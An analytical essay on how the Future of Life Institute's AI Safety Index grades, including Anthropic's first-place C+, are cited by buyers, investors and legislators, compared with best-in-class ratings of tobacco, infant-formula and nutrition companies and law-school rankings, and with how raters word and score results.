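The trade publication eWeek printed the scores of the three leaders in the first paragraph of eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), dated 9 August. It then warned that the scores "are not certifications" of how safely a model performs in use. A company with a high mark for governance or disclosure may still sell a model that is easy to attack in a particular setting. eWeek considers the index more useful for judging how a supplier is run than for choosing a product, and advises purchasing teams to ask suppliers for:

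- current test results, with independent testing where it exists
- procedures for responding to incidents
- monitoring after the model is in use
- an explanation of any major change to the company's safety commitments

On the last point, eWeek notes that all four of the highest-ranked companies would have to explain their retreat from pausing.

Enterprise DNA, a consultancy that helps businesses adopt AI, gave similar advice after the index came out. It treated the top grade as a reason for caution rather than proof of safety, telling business leaders that "the best-in-class is still a C+" and that they face real risk even when they choose well. It therefore advised them to have people review the AI's work, keep records of what it does and decide in advance who deals with problems.

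Enterprise DNA's other conclusions go beyond what FLI found. It writes that the index "should not be read as a reason to avoid AI" and that the choice of supplier matters more than the choice of whether to use AI. The second claim is reasonable for a company that will buy an AI product anyway. But FLI didn't examine whether a business would be safer without AI, and Enterprise DNA, a consultancy that sells help with AI, has an interest in the answer. Its page also offers readers a free guide to using Claude, the product of the top-ranked company.

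Enterprise DNA also says that a C+ is not a passing grade in most academic settings, although American colleges usually give credit for one. The mistake probably does little harm, because it makes Enterprise DNA's advice more cautious.

Enterprise DNA also misattributed a quotation. It credits the index's researchers with saying that the voluntary safety system "has begun eroding" before governments have set up a lasting alternative, but the wording comes from an Axios reporter's explanation of what the report suggested. The error made FLI sound harsher than its own text. Misattribution could as easily make a rater sound kinder, if a reporter's friendly paraphrase were cited as an expert finding.

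Nemko Digital's article on IBM is the counterexample, because it uses a scorecard to recommend a supplier, which is much easier to do with a 95 than with a C+. The article gives the score and concedes that IBM doesn't claim to match the leading labs on quality. But it goes beyond transparency to a broader endorsement when it tells organizations "committed to trustworthy and compliant AI" to take note.

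Three articles are too few to show how businesses choose their suppliers. A purchasing department may use FLI's ranking, with or without the grades, in an internal spreadsheet that nobody outside will see.

### Investors

Investors have their own scorecards. In June 2026 the data company PitchBook published *Anthropic* (Rolfes, 2026), an analyst note on Anthropic's coming share offering that includes a scorecard rating the quality of the business. Rolfes's verdict was "Quality confirmed. Price pending." The open question was whether the prospectus would justify a valuation of $965 billion. The answer depends much more on revenue and computing costs than on safety practices.

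Some investment writing does present safety as a commercial strength. InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* lists reliability for regulated industries among Claude's three main selling points, citing Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation, its Long-Term Benefit Trust and its steady output of safety research. FLI's reviewers considered much the same facts when they graded governance and existential safety. An investor who already knows these facts can form a favorable opinion of Anthropic without seeing FLI's C+.

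Some small investors heard about the ranking. Jain (2025) reported the Winter 2025 results for Stocktwits, a site for people who trade shares, and opened by saying that Anthropic and OpenAI ranked highest. The article also mentioned that the approach to AI safety needed a fundamental rethink.

The best-documented intervention by a large investor went against Anthropic. Mark Levine, New York City's comptroller, oversees one of the largest public pension funds in the United States. In October 2026 he urged the company to pause its share offering until it had resolved concerns about governance, safety and the pace of development, according to Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO*. *纽约市审计长要求Anthropic推迟IPO 直到AI风险得到更好控制* (2026), from the Chinese financial site Eastmoney, describes his reasoning. Amodei had called on the whole industry to slow down, and Levine argued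 that a company that wants caution in building AI should be equally cautious about when it sells shares.

Levine did not need a grade to support the letter, because Anthropic could hardly dispute its own chief executive. FLI's finding that no company is adequately safe would also have supported the letter, but Anthropic could have disputed FLI's methods, as Mistral did.

### Legislators and other officials

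Other officials also based their case on what Anthropic had said about itself. *Anthropic一天两被问询 IPO文件引美议员关注* (杨, 2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to Amodei on 27 October, the day after the prospectus became public. Warren was "deeply concerned" about the risks Anthropic had disclosed. She asked whether the company's safety controls matched its models' abilities and how money from the stock market would affect the danger. She also asked about spending commitments that Anthropic cannot cancel, and how much of its revenue growth came from customers with no investment or financing ties to it.

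Three House Democrats, Frank Pallone, Zoe Lofgren and Jamie Raskin, wrote to Anthropic and four other companies on the same day. They asked for a list of incidents in which a model had escaped control or someone had bypassed its safeguards. They also wanted to hear about new incidents within 48 hours, or within 24 if critical infrastructure was involved.

The legislators wanted to learn, within days, facts that the companies might not have made public. A scorecard would have been little use for this. FLI tracks serious incidents, but it publishes only twice a year and cannot verify what the companies report.

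In November, officials from five Democratic-led states also wrote to Anthropic to ask how it reconciled its warnings about catastrophic risk with its plan to sell shares, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic上市前遭质疑 美国五州民主党官员要求提高透明度* (2026). The question has some merit, and ranking first in a safety index doesn't answer it. A company that expects its product to endanger humanity would normally struggle to find buyers for its shares, and it would mislead the public if it played down the danger to attract them.

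Press accounts of a letter can leave out a footnote, so one of these officials may have cited a scorecard in passing. There is also no prominent case of a legislator opposing regulation because Anthropic ranks first, or demanding it because the best grade is a C+. Some legislator has quite possibly made one of these arguments somewhere in the many thousands of pages of hearings and parliamentary debates. But if grades were giving governments an important reason to wait, the companies' political allies would probably cite them more often.

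One such citation comes from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which began when the company refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War labeled the company a supply-chain risk. Nolan reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, finding that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. A divided appeals panel upheld the label in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

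A safety grade would not show that the government retaliated or that Anthropic threatens national security. The two sides also mean different things by a safe supplier. FLI's reviewers treat the industry's growing military ties as a possible harm, so Anthropic's refusal could only help its grade. The Pentagon saw the same refusal as part of what made the company a risk.

### Why Anthropic might not advertise first place

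The simplest explanation is that a C+ makes a poor advertisement. This may be part of the reason, but IBM advertised a 64 by calling it a top-five rank, and Anthropic could do the same with its first place. Its score would be harder to hide, though, because most reports of its first place mention the C+, whereas few people know what IBM scored in 2024. If the low grade is the main obstacle, we should expect Anthropic to start advertising its rank once it earns an A, just as IBM has promoted its results more since it scored 95.

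Anthropic may also have little to gain from citing its grades. People thought of it as the careful company before FLI published any, and investors such as InterCapital credit its safety work without mentioning a rater. A ranking helps an unknown company more than one with an established reputation. Stanford's index gave IBM, which few people would list among the leading AI developers, a way to stand out from better-known rivals.

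Citing FLI would also send people to FLI's report, where they would read about Anthropic's retreat from its pause commitment and its part in driving the race. Anthropic would find it awkward to dismiss FLI's criticism after telling everyone to trust FLI's judgment. Three of FLI's leaders signed the MisAnthropic Statement in November, which gives the company even less reason to promote their work. IBM runs no comparable risk in citing Stanford, whose researchers grade disclosure and have not called for a ban on IBM's main product.

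A company can also lose political support because of its reputation for safety. Anthropic told investors that its positions on AI regulation and safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). It fears selective investigations and worse treatment in government contracts. But it also said it expects to keep speaking out on AI policy, so this worry has not made it quiet about safety in general and can't explain much of the silence about one index.

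I find Anthropic's established reputation and the awkwardness of endorsing FLI the most convincing of these explanations. Unlike the political risk, they explain why Anthropic talks about safety constantly but doesn't mention the raters. They also fit with Anthropic answering FLI's survey, since a company may want to avoid a bad grade without wanting to publicize a mediocre one.

All of this assumes that Anthropic doesn't use the ranking. Its sales staff may well mention it when a bank asks how Claude compares with ChatGPT, and its recruiters may mention it to an engineer with an offer from OpenAI. A slide from such a meeting would show whether they also mention Anthropic's C+ grade.

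## How "best in class" ratings have worked in other industries

British American Tobacco (BAT) spent years publicizing its place in a sustainability index. No frontier AI developer seems to have done the same with FLI's grades. Outside raters have assessed cigarette, baby formula and chemical companies, as well as law schools, for much longer than they have assessed AI developers, long enough to show how organizations use good ratings and respond to bad ones.

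### A tobacco company in a sustainability index

The Dow Jones Sustainability Indices date from 1999 and list companies for investors who care about environmental and social conduct. BAT's press release *British American Tobacco is the only tobacco company* (2019) announced that the company had made the indices for the 18th year running and was the only tobacco company in the World Index, the most prestigious of them. BAT had the best score in its industry in 11 of 21 categories, including human rights, and full marks in four. Simon Cleverly, its head of corporate affairs, said the listing recognized BAT's "commitment to upholding the highest standards of corporate conduct" in every country where it operates.

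Cigarettes kill more than 8 million people a year, according to Tobacco Tactics' *CSR*, part of a University of Bath project that monitors the industry. A cigarette maker can still lead a sustainability index because the index compares each company with others in its own industry and takes roughly the best tenth of each. Suppose a company's true score were the quality of its practices, *p*, minus the harm done by its industry's product, *h*. The gap between two tobacco companies would be

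(*p*<sub>1</sub> − *h*) − (*p*<sub>2</sub> − *h*) = *p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>.

Best-in-class ratings compare companies only with others in their industry, so a harm that all of them cause doesn't affect the ranking, however large it is. Tobacco companies are instead ranked on things like labor policies and environmental reporting, where one can be much better than another. Dangers that all nine AI developers share likewise don't affect their order in the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) ranking.

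BAT's release said the index recognizes only companies "in the world's top 10%" for environmental, social and governance performance. This presented a comparison among tobacco companies as a comparison with all companies. RobecoSAM, the firm that ran the assessment, didn't object. Its representative Manjit Jus congratulated BAT in the same release and praised the assessment for identifying companies well placed to meet future sustainability challenges.

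The index's annual changes show that membership is a poor absolute measure of sustainability. In the 2024 review, the largest companies to join the World Index included the aircraft maker Airbus, the oil services company Schlumberger and the arms manufacturer BAE Systems, while Google's parent company, Alphabet, was among the largest to leave (S&P Dow Jones Indices, 2024). In the 2026 review, the pipeline operator Enbridge joined and Microsoft left (S&P Dow Jones Indices, 2026). If membership were an absolute measure, this would mean that Enbridge had become more sustainable than Microsoft.

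In *We're listed in DJSI for 19th consecutive year* (2020), BAT says that cigarettes pose serious health risks, which people can avoid only by quitting or never starting. On the same page, it calls its listing "testament" to its effort to reduce the harm. Anthropic's prospectus and "safety-first" speeches similarly combine a warning with a claim to be careful.

### What the credentials bought

Tobacco companies wanted their good works to bring them access to policymakers as well as a better image. *Corporate Social Responsibility and Access to Policy Élites* (Fooks, Gilmore and colleagues, 2011) reviewed internal industry documents and found that social responsibility policies could give a company access at the highest level. BAT had been working on its social responsibility strategy since 1997, and in 2000 it announced a gift of £3.8 million for a center for corporate social responsibility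 at the University of Nottingham. According to Tobacco Tactics, award ceremonies can also bring tobacco executives together with senior officials, especially from finance and trade ministries.

These documents are better evidence than anything in the AI record that credentials can help an industry influence governments. But they cover a whole program of donations, reports and partnerships, and don't show what a place in an index contributed on its own.

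EQUAL-SALARY, a Swiss foundation, certifies that employers pay men and women equally. Tobacco Tactics counted 73 certified companies, 47 of them national branches of Philip Morris International. A cigarette company may well pay fairly, and the certificate covers only pay. Still, the count suggests that credentials appeal most to companies whose main product has given them a bad name. If AI developers behave similarly, the first to advertise a safety grade widely may be one recovering from a scandal rather than Anthropic, whose reputation is already good.

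Ratings and disclosure programs helped researchers learn more about the tobacco industry's pollution, but they also helped the industry gain partners. *The environmental externalities of tobacco manufacturing* reports that companies released more detailed environmental data when they took part in the United Nations Global Compact, a voluntary program for responsible business. Taking part in the Compact and reporting to the Carbon Disclosure Project also gave them a "veneer of respectability." The Global Compact began excluding tobacco companies in September 2017.

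### Nestlé and a pass mark that moved

The ranking in the tobacco case has no pass mark. The British company FTSE launched FTSE4Good, an index for responsible investors, in 2001. Its entry criteria work as a pass mark, but critics accuse Nestlé of overstating what its listing in the index meant.

Nestlé is the largest seller of infant formula. In 1981 the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a code restricting how companies promote breast-milk substitutes, because formula-fed babies fall ill more often and, in poor conditions, die more often. Campaigners have long boycotted Nestlé for violating the code. FTSE at first excluded every baby-food manufacturer from its FTSE4Good index. It relaxed its rules in 2003 and again in September 2010, according to Baby Milk Action (2014), a British group that campaigns against formula marketing. Nestlé became the first company to meet the 2010 criteria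 and entered the index in March 2011 (FTSE, 2013).

FTSE's chief executive, Mark Makepeace, defended the change in a letter to the campaigners (FTSE, 2011). He wrote that under the earlier rules "we were not able to engage the companies as they were all being excluded." In FTSE's experience, once leading companies can meet a standard, others compete to meet it too, and the rater can then raise it. Under this approach, the rater first lowers the standard until at least one company can meet it.

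Makepeace denied that the new criteria were weaker than the WHO code. The criteria required a company to align its policies with the code, and they covered staff training, whistleblowing, internal monitoring and public reports. FTSE also hired the audit firm PwC to visit two high-risk countries, India and Zambia. Few AI developers face demands this serious. But the criteria concentrated on countries where babies are most at risk, whereas the code applies everywhere. The auditors checked whether Nestlé's conduct matched its own stated policies and did not rule on alleged violations of the code.

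A company can pass that kind of audit by promising less. In 2010, Nestlé revised its instructions to allow advertising of formula for children over one, even under the brand name of its infant formula, according to a Methodist investment committee report quoted by Baby Milk Action. Baby Milk Action (2015) writes that Nestlé itself said its policies permitted 90 percent of the violations campaigners had documented. Anthropic's safety policy provides for a similar outside check on whether the company follows its own procedures, but that check would not have caught the company weakening its pause commitment.

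Nestlé then cited the listing for more than it showed. In the 2011 letter, Makepeace acknowledged that the company had mentioned compliance with the WHO code in the same sentence as its FTSE4Good membership. FTSE reminded Nestlé that it had assessed the company against its own criteria, not the code. In January 2014 Nestlé's chairman, Peter Brabeck-Letmathé, nevertheless told *The Guardian* that because of FTSE4Good's audits "we have to prove that we are complying with the WHO code," and that Nestlé had so far been able to. Nestlé kept its listing, although Baby Milk Action reports that FTSE agreed the remark was inaccurate.

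The listing also led one of Nestlé's opponents to stop boycotting the company. In July 2010 the assembly of the United Reformed Church, a British Protestant denomination, renewed its support for the boycott but said it expected to end that support if FTSE4Good admitted Nestlé. Two months later FTSE changed the criteria, and after Nestlé entered the index the church's leaders dropped the boycott. Baby Milk Action asked them to consult the assembly again because the standard had changed. They replied that the resolution bound them. Nestlé later told the public that the church had dropped the boycott "as a result of our inclusion" in the index.

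Both sides agree on that sequence, which makes it good evidence that a rating can end opposition to a company. Nobody has shown a similar change of position for AI safety grades. But the church had committed in advance to defer to a rater whose criteria it did not control. A legislature could do the same by writing "a passing grade from a recognized rater" into law without specifying what a pass requires.

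### First in nutrition, thirteenth for healthy products

The Access to Nutrition Index, from a Dutch nonprofit now known as ATNI, resembles FLI's index more closely. The nonprofit scores and ranks large food companies, and criticizes even the leaders. In the first edition, only three companies scored above 5 out of 10. Danone came first, although the nonprofit called the reported breaches of the WHO code on infant formula marketing "a significant concern," according to DairyReporter's *Danone tops nutrition commitment index despite infant formula marketing ‘concerns’* (2013).

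Nestlé and its rater described the results of the next edition differently. Nestlé's *Access to Nutrition Index* (2016) announces that the company ranked first for its marketing of breast-milk substitutes. It gives no score, but it does include the advice that manufacturers should align their policies fully with the code. Access to Nutrition Foundation's *World's Largest Food Companies Urged to Step up Efforts* (2016), the rater's own release, says that none of the six baby-food companies had a fully compliant policy. Researchers had found numerous breaches in Vietnam and Indonesia, and the foundation thought every company's policies and management needed an overhaul. A parent who read only Nestlé's announcement would have learned that Nestlé ranked first, but not that all six companies had failed to meet the standard.

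In 2018 Nestlé came first overall. Its release, which Brand Spur's *Nestlé tops 2018 Global Access to Nutrition Index* (2018) reprinted, said that the result "confirms Nestlé's leadership in nutrition, health, and wellness." The details in ATNI's *Global Index 2018* (2018) are less flattering:

| What ATNI measured | Nestlé's result | Nestlé's rank |
|---|---|---|
| Overall: governance, policies, marketing, labeling and other practices | 6.8 out of 10 | 1 |
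| Healthiness of its products | 3.8 out of 10 | 13 |
| Marketing of breast-milk substitutes | 45% | 2 |

Nestlé reported that healthy products brought in more than 80 percent of its revenue. ATNI estimated 19 percent, using a public rating system and data from nine countries. Differences in how serving sizes were treated may explain part of the gap, but ATNI still thought Nestlé's definition of "healthy" needed urgent reassessment. *Concerns raised over healthiness of major food & beverage companies' products* (2018), a release carried by Duurzaam Ondernemen, quotes ATNI's acting chair calling it "alarming" that less than a third of the surveyed products across the industry were healthy.

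A company could thus lead on nutrition policy and rank thirteenth on the products it sold. FLI's grades carry a similar risk, because much of the evidence behind them consists of policies, plans and disclosures. Nutrition raters can check policies against products on the shelf. They did so for breast-milk substitutes in five countries, and ATNI's *BMS Index 2024* (2024) gives Nestlé 35.7 percent for its corporate policies and management but only 6.6 percent for its conduct in those countries. No AI rater can yet make a comparable check of the models developers keep in-house.

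Reckitt's *Ranked No. 1 in the Access to Nutrition Initiative report* (2021) announces first place for responsible lobbying among the nine largest formula companies, again without a score. Other organizations also cite these ranks. When B Lab, the nonprofit that certifies businesses as "B Corps," discussed whether a Danone subsidiary was eligible for certification, it cited Danone's first place in ATNI's 2021 index and its score of 68 percent. ATNI's *BMS/CF Chapter Global Index 2021* (2021) found that none of the nine companies followed all of the WHO's recommendations, so Danone's rank was helping its subsidiary toward a second credential even though Danone itself fell short.

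### Do poor ratings make companies improve?

The average score in the nutrition index rose from 2.5 to 3.3 between 2016 and 2018, and the number of companies scoring at least 5 rose from two to nine. FTSE (2015) cites University of Edinburgh research in which up to 75 percent of companies, depending on the theme, moved to meet FTSE's criteria. None of these figures shows what the companies would have done without a rating. FTSE had also changed its criteria for infant formula makers to start a competition among them, but the competition was slow. According to Nestlé's *What is FTSE4Good?*, Danone joined the index in June 2017, more than six years after Nestlé.

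Chatterji and Toffel (2010), in *How firms respond to being rated*, had a better comparison. They studied several hundred companies and the environmental ratings that an independent agency published for socially minded investors. The agency had expanded its coverage, so the two researchers could follow companies from before their first rating until after it and compare them with others over the same years. In outline, the estimate was

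effect = (change at poorly rated companies) − (change at the other companies).

The subtraction removes anything that affected all the companies alike, such as a recession. Chicago Booth Review's *One way to tame polluters* (2015) summarizes the finding that companies with poor ratings later cut their toxic emissions more than companies with good ratings or none. Chatterji and Toffel expected the strongest response from companies that could improve cheaply or had more to gain, and the response was stronger where improvements were cheap.

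This is the best support for public grades from outside AI, but FLI's record doesn't match it well. The best-graded developers improved most, and most companies didn't make even the easy improvements that FLI had requested. Investors who used the environmental ratings could also avoid a badly rated company's shares, while FLI's readers mostly have no similar way to put pressure on a developer. Emissions are also easier to verify. American factories must report their toxic releases to the government each year, so Chatterji and Toffel could measure pollution directly. An equivalent study of AI would need a measure of danger independent of the grades and the developers' own accounts.

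Ratings may also affect companies indirectly. *Can Ratings Have Indirect Effects* (Sharkey and Bromley, 2015) found that companies often had lower emissions when more of their peers received environmental ratings, though the relationship varied with whether the company itself was rated, whether its rating was good, and how much competition and regulation it faced. By this reasoning, adding companies to FLI's index is useful even if they all receive failing grades. However, the index covers only nine companies, too few to detect such an effect statistically.

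### What law schools did about their rank

Max Tegmark took the *U.S. News* rankings as a model for FLI's index. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied how American law schools respond to those rankings, first in *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007) and later in a book, *Engines of Anxiety*. For the book, they interviewed more than 200 admissions officers, deans and others, according to Higher Ed Dive. Many law schools responded by trying to improve their measurements instead of the education they provided.

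Admissions test scores counted for 12.5 percent of a school's rank. Schools therefore favored applicants with high scores over those who were stronger in other ways, and moved scholarship money from students who needed it to wealthier ones with higher scores. This reduced the enrollment of Black and Latino students. Some schools calculated target numbers for each entering class. Because the ranking counted only first-year students' scores, schools could reject applicants with low scores, then admit them as second-year transfers. Schools also mailed advertisements of their professors' achievements to impress the academics who filled in the reputation survey.

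That survey made the ranking partly self-fulfilling. Few people know much about dozens of law schools, so respondents could rely on a school's previous rank. FLI's reviewers see far more evidence than those respondents did, but they also know that Anthropic came first last time and has a reputation for caution. An unusually careful newcomer might not get the same benefit of the doubt.

AI developers could also game their grades. A company could run its most expensive safety tests only on the flagship model that FLI will assess, or publish a long policy because reviewers reward detail. At present it would gain little, since few customers choose a model by its safety grade. Law schools both respond to their ranking and try to game it because they lose applicants and donors when they slip a few places. If AI safety grades ever mattered as much, they would probably create both the incentive Tegmark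 wants and attempts to game the grades.

Yale Law School, long ranked first by *U.S. News*, stopped supplying data to the magazine in November 2022 and criticized the ranking's effects. The magazine kept ranking it using public information. FLI relies on confidential answers for part of its evidence, so it would have a harder time replacing the information if a top-rated company stopped cooperating.

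### How people judge a rank, a score or a label

Critics and defenders of AI scorecards both assume that a first-place rank impresses people more than a mediocre score puts them off. Experiments on consumer choice make this plausible. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (1996), the behavioral scientist Christopher Hsee asked students how much they would pay for secondhand music dictionaries. Some students saw one dictionary, and others saw two side by side.

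| | 10,000 entries, like new | 20,000 entries, torn cover |
|---|---|---|
| Students who saw one dictionary | $24 | $20 |
| Students who saw both | $19 | $27 |

Anyone can tell that a torn cover is bad, but few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, so students who saw only one dictionary relied on the cover's condition. Students could judge the number of entries only by comparing dictionaries, and the comparison reversed the preference.

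Most people can't interpret a score of 2.66 on its own, while "first of nine" is easy to understand. A letter grade falls somewhere in between, since people who went to American schools have a sense of what a C+ means. This would explain why IBM's 64 out of 100 was easier to leave out than Anthropic's grade, and why business guides reacted to the letter rather than the 2.66.

Hsee also tested whether a reference point could make an obscure number meaningful. People considered CD players that differed in how many discs they held and in sound distortion, expressed as a tiny percentage. Those who saw only one player paid little attention to distortion. When Hsee also told people the best and worst distortion figures on the market, they gave distortion much more weight.

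Applied to safety grades, this remedy could make a C+ look excellent, because people would learn that developers' grades run from F to C+. To judge whether a C+ is adequate, they would need a pass mark instead. Hsee's participants were choosing small purchases for themselves, so the experiments don't show how voters or regulators would react to a danger that affects everyone.

An earlier experiment with AI labels suggests that outside approval raises trust. Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues, in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302. Survey participants trusted AI systems more, and were more willing to use them, when the systems had a certification label. The effect was larger when the stakes were higher. Interviewees thought a label could ease worries about privacy and data more than worries about how well the system performed.

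A certification label means that a product has met some standard, which no AI developer can claim based on FLI's index. The experiment therefore shows what a company might gain if the public mistook first place for a certificate. It does not show how often people make that mistake, and its participants responded to imagined situations rather than deciding whether to rely on a real system.

### Rules on presenting and advertising a rating

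Since July 2026, EU Regulation 2024/3005 has required companies that sell environmental, social and governance ratings to disclose whether a rating is absolute or relative, explain their methods, and state how much weight each part of a combined rating carries. An investor could then learn that a rating like BAT's compares the company with others in its industry rather than with a fixed standard.

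But the duty falls mainly on the rater. A company that boasts about its rating in a press release doesn't have to repeat the explanation under this regulation. The rules target ratings for financial markets, so they probably don't cover a free AI safety scorecard from an American nonprofit.

Another set of European rules has already led to a new name for BAT's index. The European Securities and Markets Authority issued guidelines on investment funds that use words such as "sustainability" in their names. In response, the Dow Jones Sustainability World Index became the Dow Jones Best-in-Class World Index in February 2025, according to S&P Dow Jones Indices' *FAQ*. The new name is more accurate, but it helps only readers who know that "class" means industry. A more accurate name also doesn't necessarily come with a stricter test. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *What's in a Name* (2025) explains that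 the company kept the methodology of its S&P 500 ESG Index when it renamed that index under the same guidelines.

Under advertising law, a company's claim about its rank can be illegal even if it is true. European Union rules on unfair commercial practices treat an omission as misleading if the average consumer needs the missing information and would probably decide differently with it. American regulators ask whether a claim or omission is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decision.

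In 1942 *Reader's Digest* published laboratory tests of leading cigarette brands and concluded that the differences were too small to make any brand less harmful than the others. Old Gold had the least nicotine and tar, and its manufacturer, P. Lorillard, advertised that result and urged people to read the article. The Federal Trade Commission ordered the company to stop. A federal appeals court upheld the order in 1950, writing that telling less than the whole truth is "a well known method of deception."

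An AI developer that advertised "ranked first for safety" without mentioning its C+ grade would be taking a similar risk. It would have a better defense than Lorillard, because the cigarette brands tested were nearly identical, while Anthropic's lead over most of its competitors is large. A court might also expect a bank's purchasing department to look up the index itself. Advertising law mostly protects customers, so it would do little about a lobbyist who quoted the rank to a legislator.

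## How raters design and word results to prevent misuse

Advertising law does little about a lobbyist who quotes a company's rank and omits its grade, so raters who object to this have to make it harder through their own scoring and wording. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also has a reason not to make it too hard. In the two-page summary of its Summer 2026 index, FLI writes that making companies' practices comparable creates "reputational pressure to meet higher standards." That pressure requires readers to learn which company did better. But FLI also wants to help policymakers and the public tell real safety measures from empty commitments, which requires readers not to conclude that the better company is good enough.

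### Devices in FLI's and SaferAI's reports

The Future of Life Institute grades AI companies against absolute standards. If it graded on a curve, the best of the nine companies would get an A however poor its safety practices were, and Anthropic, the top scorer, could advertise that A. Absolute standards prevent this, but anyone can still rank the companies by score. The institute does so itself. Its key findings include that Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and that Mistral "scored dead last on safety."

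SaferAI adds a plain verbal label to its percentage scores. In its July 2025 ratings of companies' risk management, it rated no company above "weak," not even Anthropic, which had the highest score at 35 percent. Few people know whether 35 percent is a good score for a safety framework, and the label makes clear that it is not. A company could still quote its score without the label, but 35 percent is not very impressive on its own.

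Separate domain grades keep a high average from hiding a serious weakness. FLI's table shows Anthropic's D+ for existential safety a few lines below its overall C+. But grading six domains also creates six more rankings for companies to win. Anthropic leads in five domains and OpenAI in the sixth, risk assessment. OpenAI could truthfully advertise first place there with a C+, the same letter grade that Anthropic and Google DeepMind received. Companies do advertise wins in a single category, as Reckitt did when it announced that it ranked first for responsible lobbying.

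FLI also tells the top scorer, Anthropic, what to fix. Its first recommendation was to reverse the retreat from pausing. The other three were to replace qualitative danger thresholds with numerical ones tied to risk, take prevention as seriously as detection, and put stronger safeguards on military use of its models. A company that cited the index as an endorsement would invite questions about all four recommendations.

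However, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) presents these recommendations on its web page as ways to raise future scores "with relatively modest effort." That is an odd way to describe one of them, a promise to stop building a dangerous model whatever competitors do. Next to the recommendations, FLI lists each company's "progress highlights." Anthropic's include "continuous industry-leading transparency," which the company could use unchanged in its marketing.

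Blunt comments from reviewers are harder to turn into praise. David Krueger of the University of Montreal calls the companies' lack of progress toward credible safety plans "scandalous," and Stuart Russell says they now plan to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so." Both comments are about the industry, so the company with the highest grade can't claim to be exempt. A publicist could still quote reviewers selectively. Russell begins by granting that "there is good work being done on AI safety," and another reviewer's description of Anthropic's plan for reducing the largest risks as "sensible but entirely inadequate" could be shortened to "sensible."

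Finally, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) publishes a page of limitations. It admits that it cannot verify companies' claims and that it may undervalue safety culture, which is hard to measure. It also says that readers should treat benchmark results as a floor and that reviewers' backgrounds inevitably shape their judgments. The page is not written for buyers in a hurry. eWeek's warning that the scores "are not certifications" is shorter and more useful, and FLI could well adopt it.

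### Where FLI puts its warnings

A warning protects only the people who see it, and FLI leaves several of its warnings out of the shorter versions of the index.

| Device | Full report | Web page | Two-page summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate domain grades | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Statement that reviewers grade by absolute standards | Yes | Yes | No |
| Recommendations to each company | Yes | Yes | No |
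| Comments from named reviewers | No, quotations are anonymous | Yes | No, quotations are anonymous |
| Limitations | A full page | A note on the cutoff date for evidence | No |
| Statement that even the leaders are far from adequate | Yes, in the results chapter | No | No |

The last row is the most serious gap because that statement is the closest the Future of Life Institute comes to a verdict on Anthropic's C+. A legislator's assistant who reads only the summary will never see it. The nearest substitute in the summary is a finding that "inadequate safety is a global problem, not a regional one." The only evidence under that heading is that three companies failed, one each from the United States, China and Europe. A reader could reasonably infer that the other six are adequate.

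The order of the findings also does little to prevent misuse. All three versions open by reporting that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind "stay on top," and none of them gives a grade in that paragraph. The Future of Life Institute did better a year earlier, when it wrote in its newsletter about the Summer 2025 edition that Anthropic had earned the highest grade, "though still just a C+." Anyone using that sentence as a credential would have to leave out the second half.

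### Restrictions on advertising

FLI doesn't appear to set conditions on how companies may use its grades, and no other AI safety rater is known to restrict the use of its own grades in advertising.

Raters of other products have tried to keep their ratings out of advertisements. For decades, Consumer Reports, an American magazine that tests household goods, forbade manufacturers to use its ratings in advertising. The maker of Regina vacuum cleaners quoted a favorable review in television commercials anyway, and the magazine's publisher sued. In 1983 a federal appeals court lifted an order against the commercials because it found that the quotations were probably fair use. An AI developer that advertised its rank in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index would probably have an even stronger defense, because a rank is a fact and copyright doesn't protect facts.

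A rater can tell companies how to cite a result and publicly correct those that shorten it. FTSE's experience with Nestlé suggests that a private reminder isn't enough, since the company's chairman overstated its FTSE4Good listing again a few years later. FLI could also voluntarily disclose what European law now requires sellers of environmental, social and governance ratings to disclose, including whether a rating is absolute or relative.

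### The Summer 2026 grades under five rules

A rater's scoring rule affects a result as much as the wording does. Five simple rules give quite different results when applied to the same grades from the Future of Life Institute's reviewers.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Average of the six domains (FLI's rule) | Anthropic leads with 2.66, then OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01 |
| Weakest domain | Anthropic and OpenAI tie at D+, Google DeepMind gets a D, and the other six get an F |
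| Pass mark of B- (2.7) on the average | Nobody passes |
| Pass mark of C (2.0) on the average | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind pass |
| Average in whole letters, without plus or minus | Three companies get a C, three a D and three an F |

The average shows how much a company does overall. Raising any domain by a full letter adds 1/6 of a point (about 0.17), so every improvement counts. But this gives a company no more reason to fix its most dangerous weakness than its least dangerous one, and the company will probably start with whichever is cheapest to fix.

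Grading a company by its weakest domain shows how bad its biggest gap is. This suits dangers that a single failure can cause, since a company with exemplary whistleblower protection could still lose control of its model. But most improvements would not raise the overall grade. Mistral failed five of the six domains and would have to improve in all five before its grade rose. Anthropic's information sharing could also fall from a B+ to a D+ without lowering its overall grade.

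A pass mark gives readers the verdict that a ranking leaves out. With the bar at B-, they would learn that no company is good enough, and Anthropic would have a strong reason to improve because it is only 0.04 points short. Unfortunately, it could close that gap with paperwork. Raising its information sharing from a B+ to an A- would give

2.66 + (3.7 − 3.3)/6 ≈ 2.73,

which passes, even though its grade for existential safety would still be a D+. A rater could prevent this by requiring a minimum in every domain. If the minimum were a C, nobody would pass, and if it were a D, the three leaders would.

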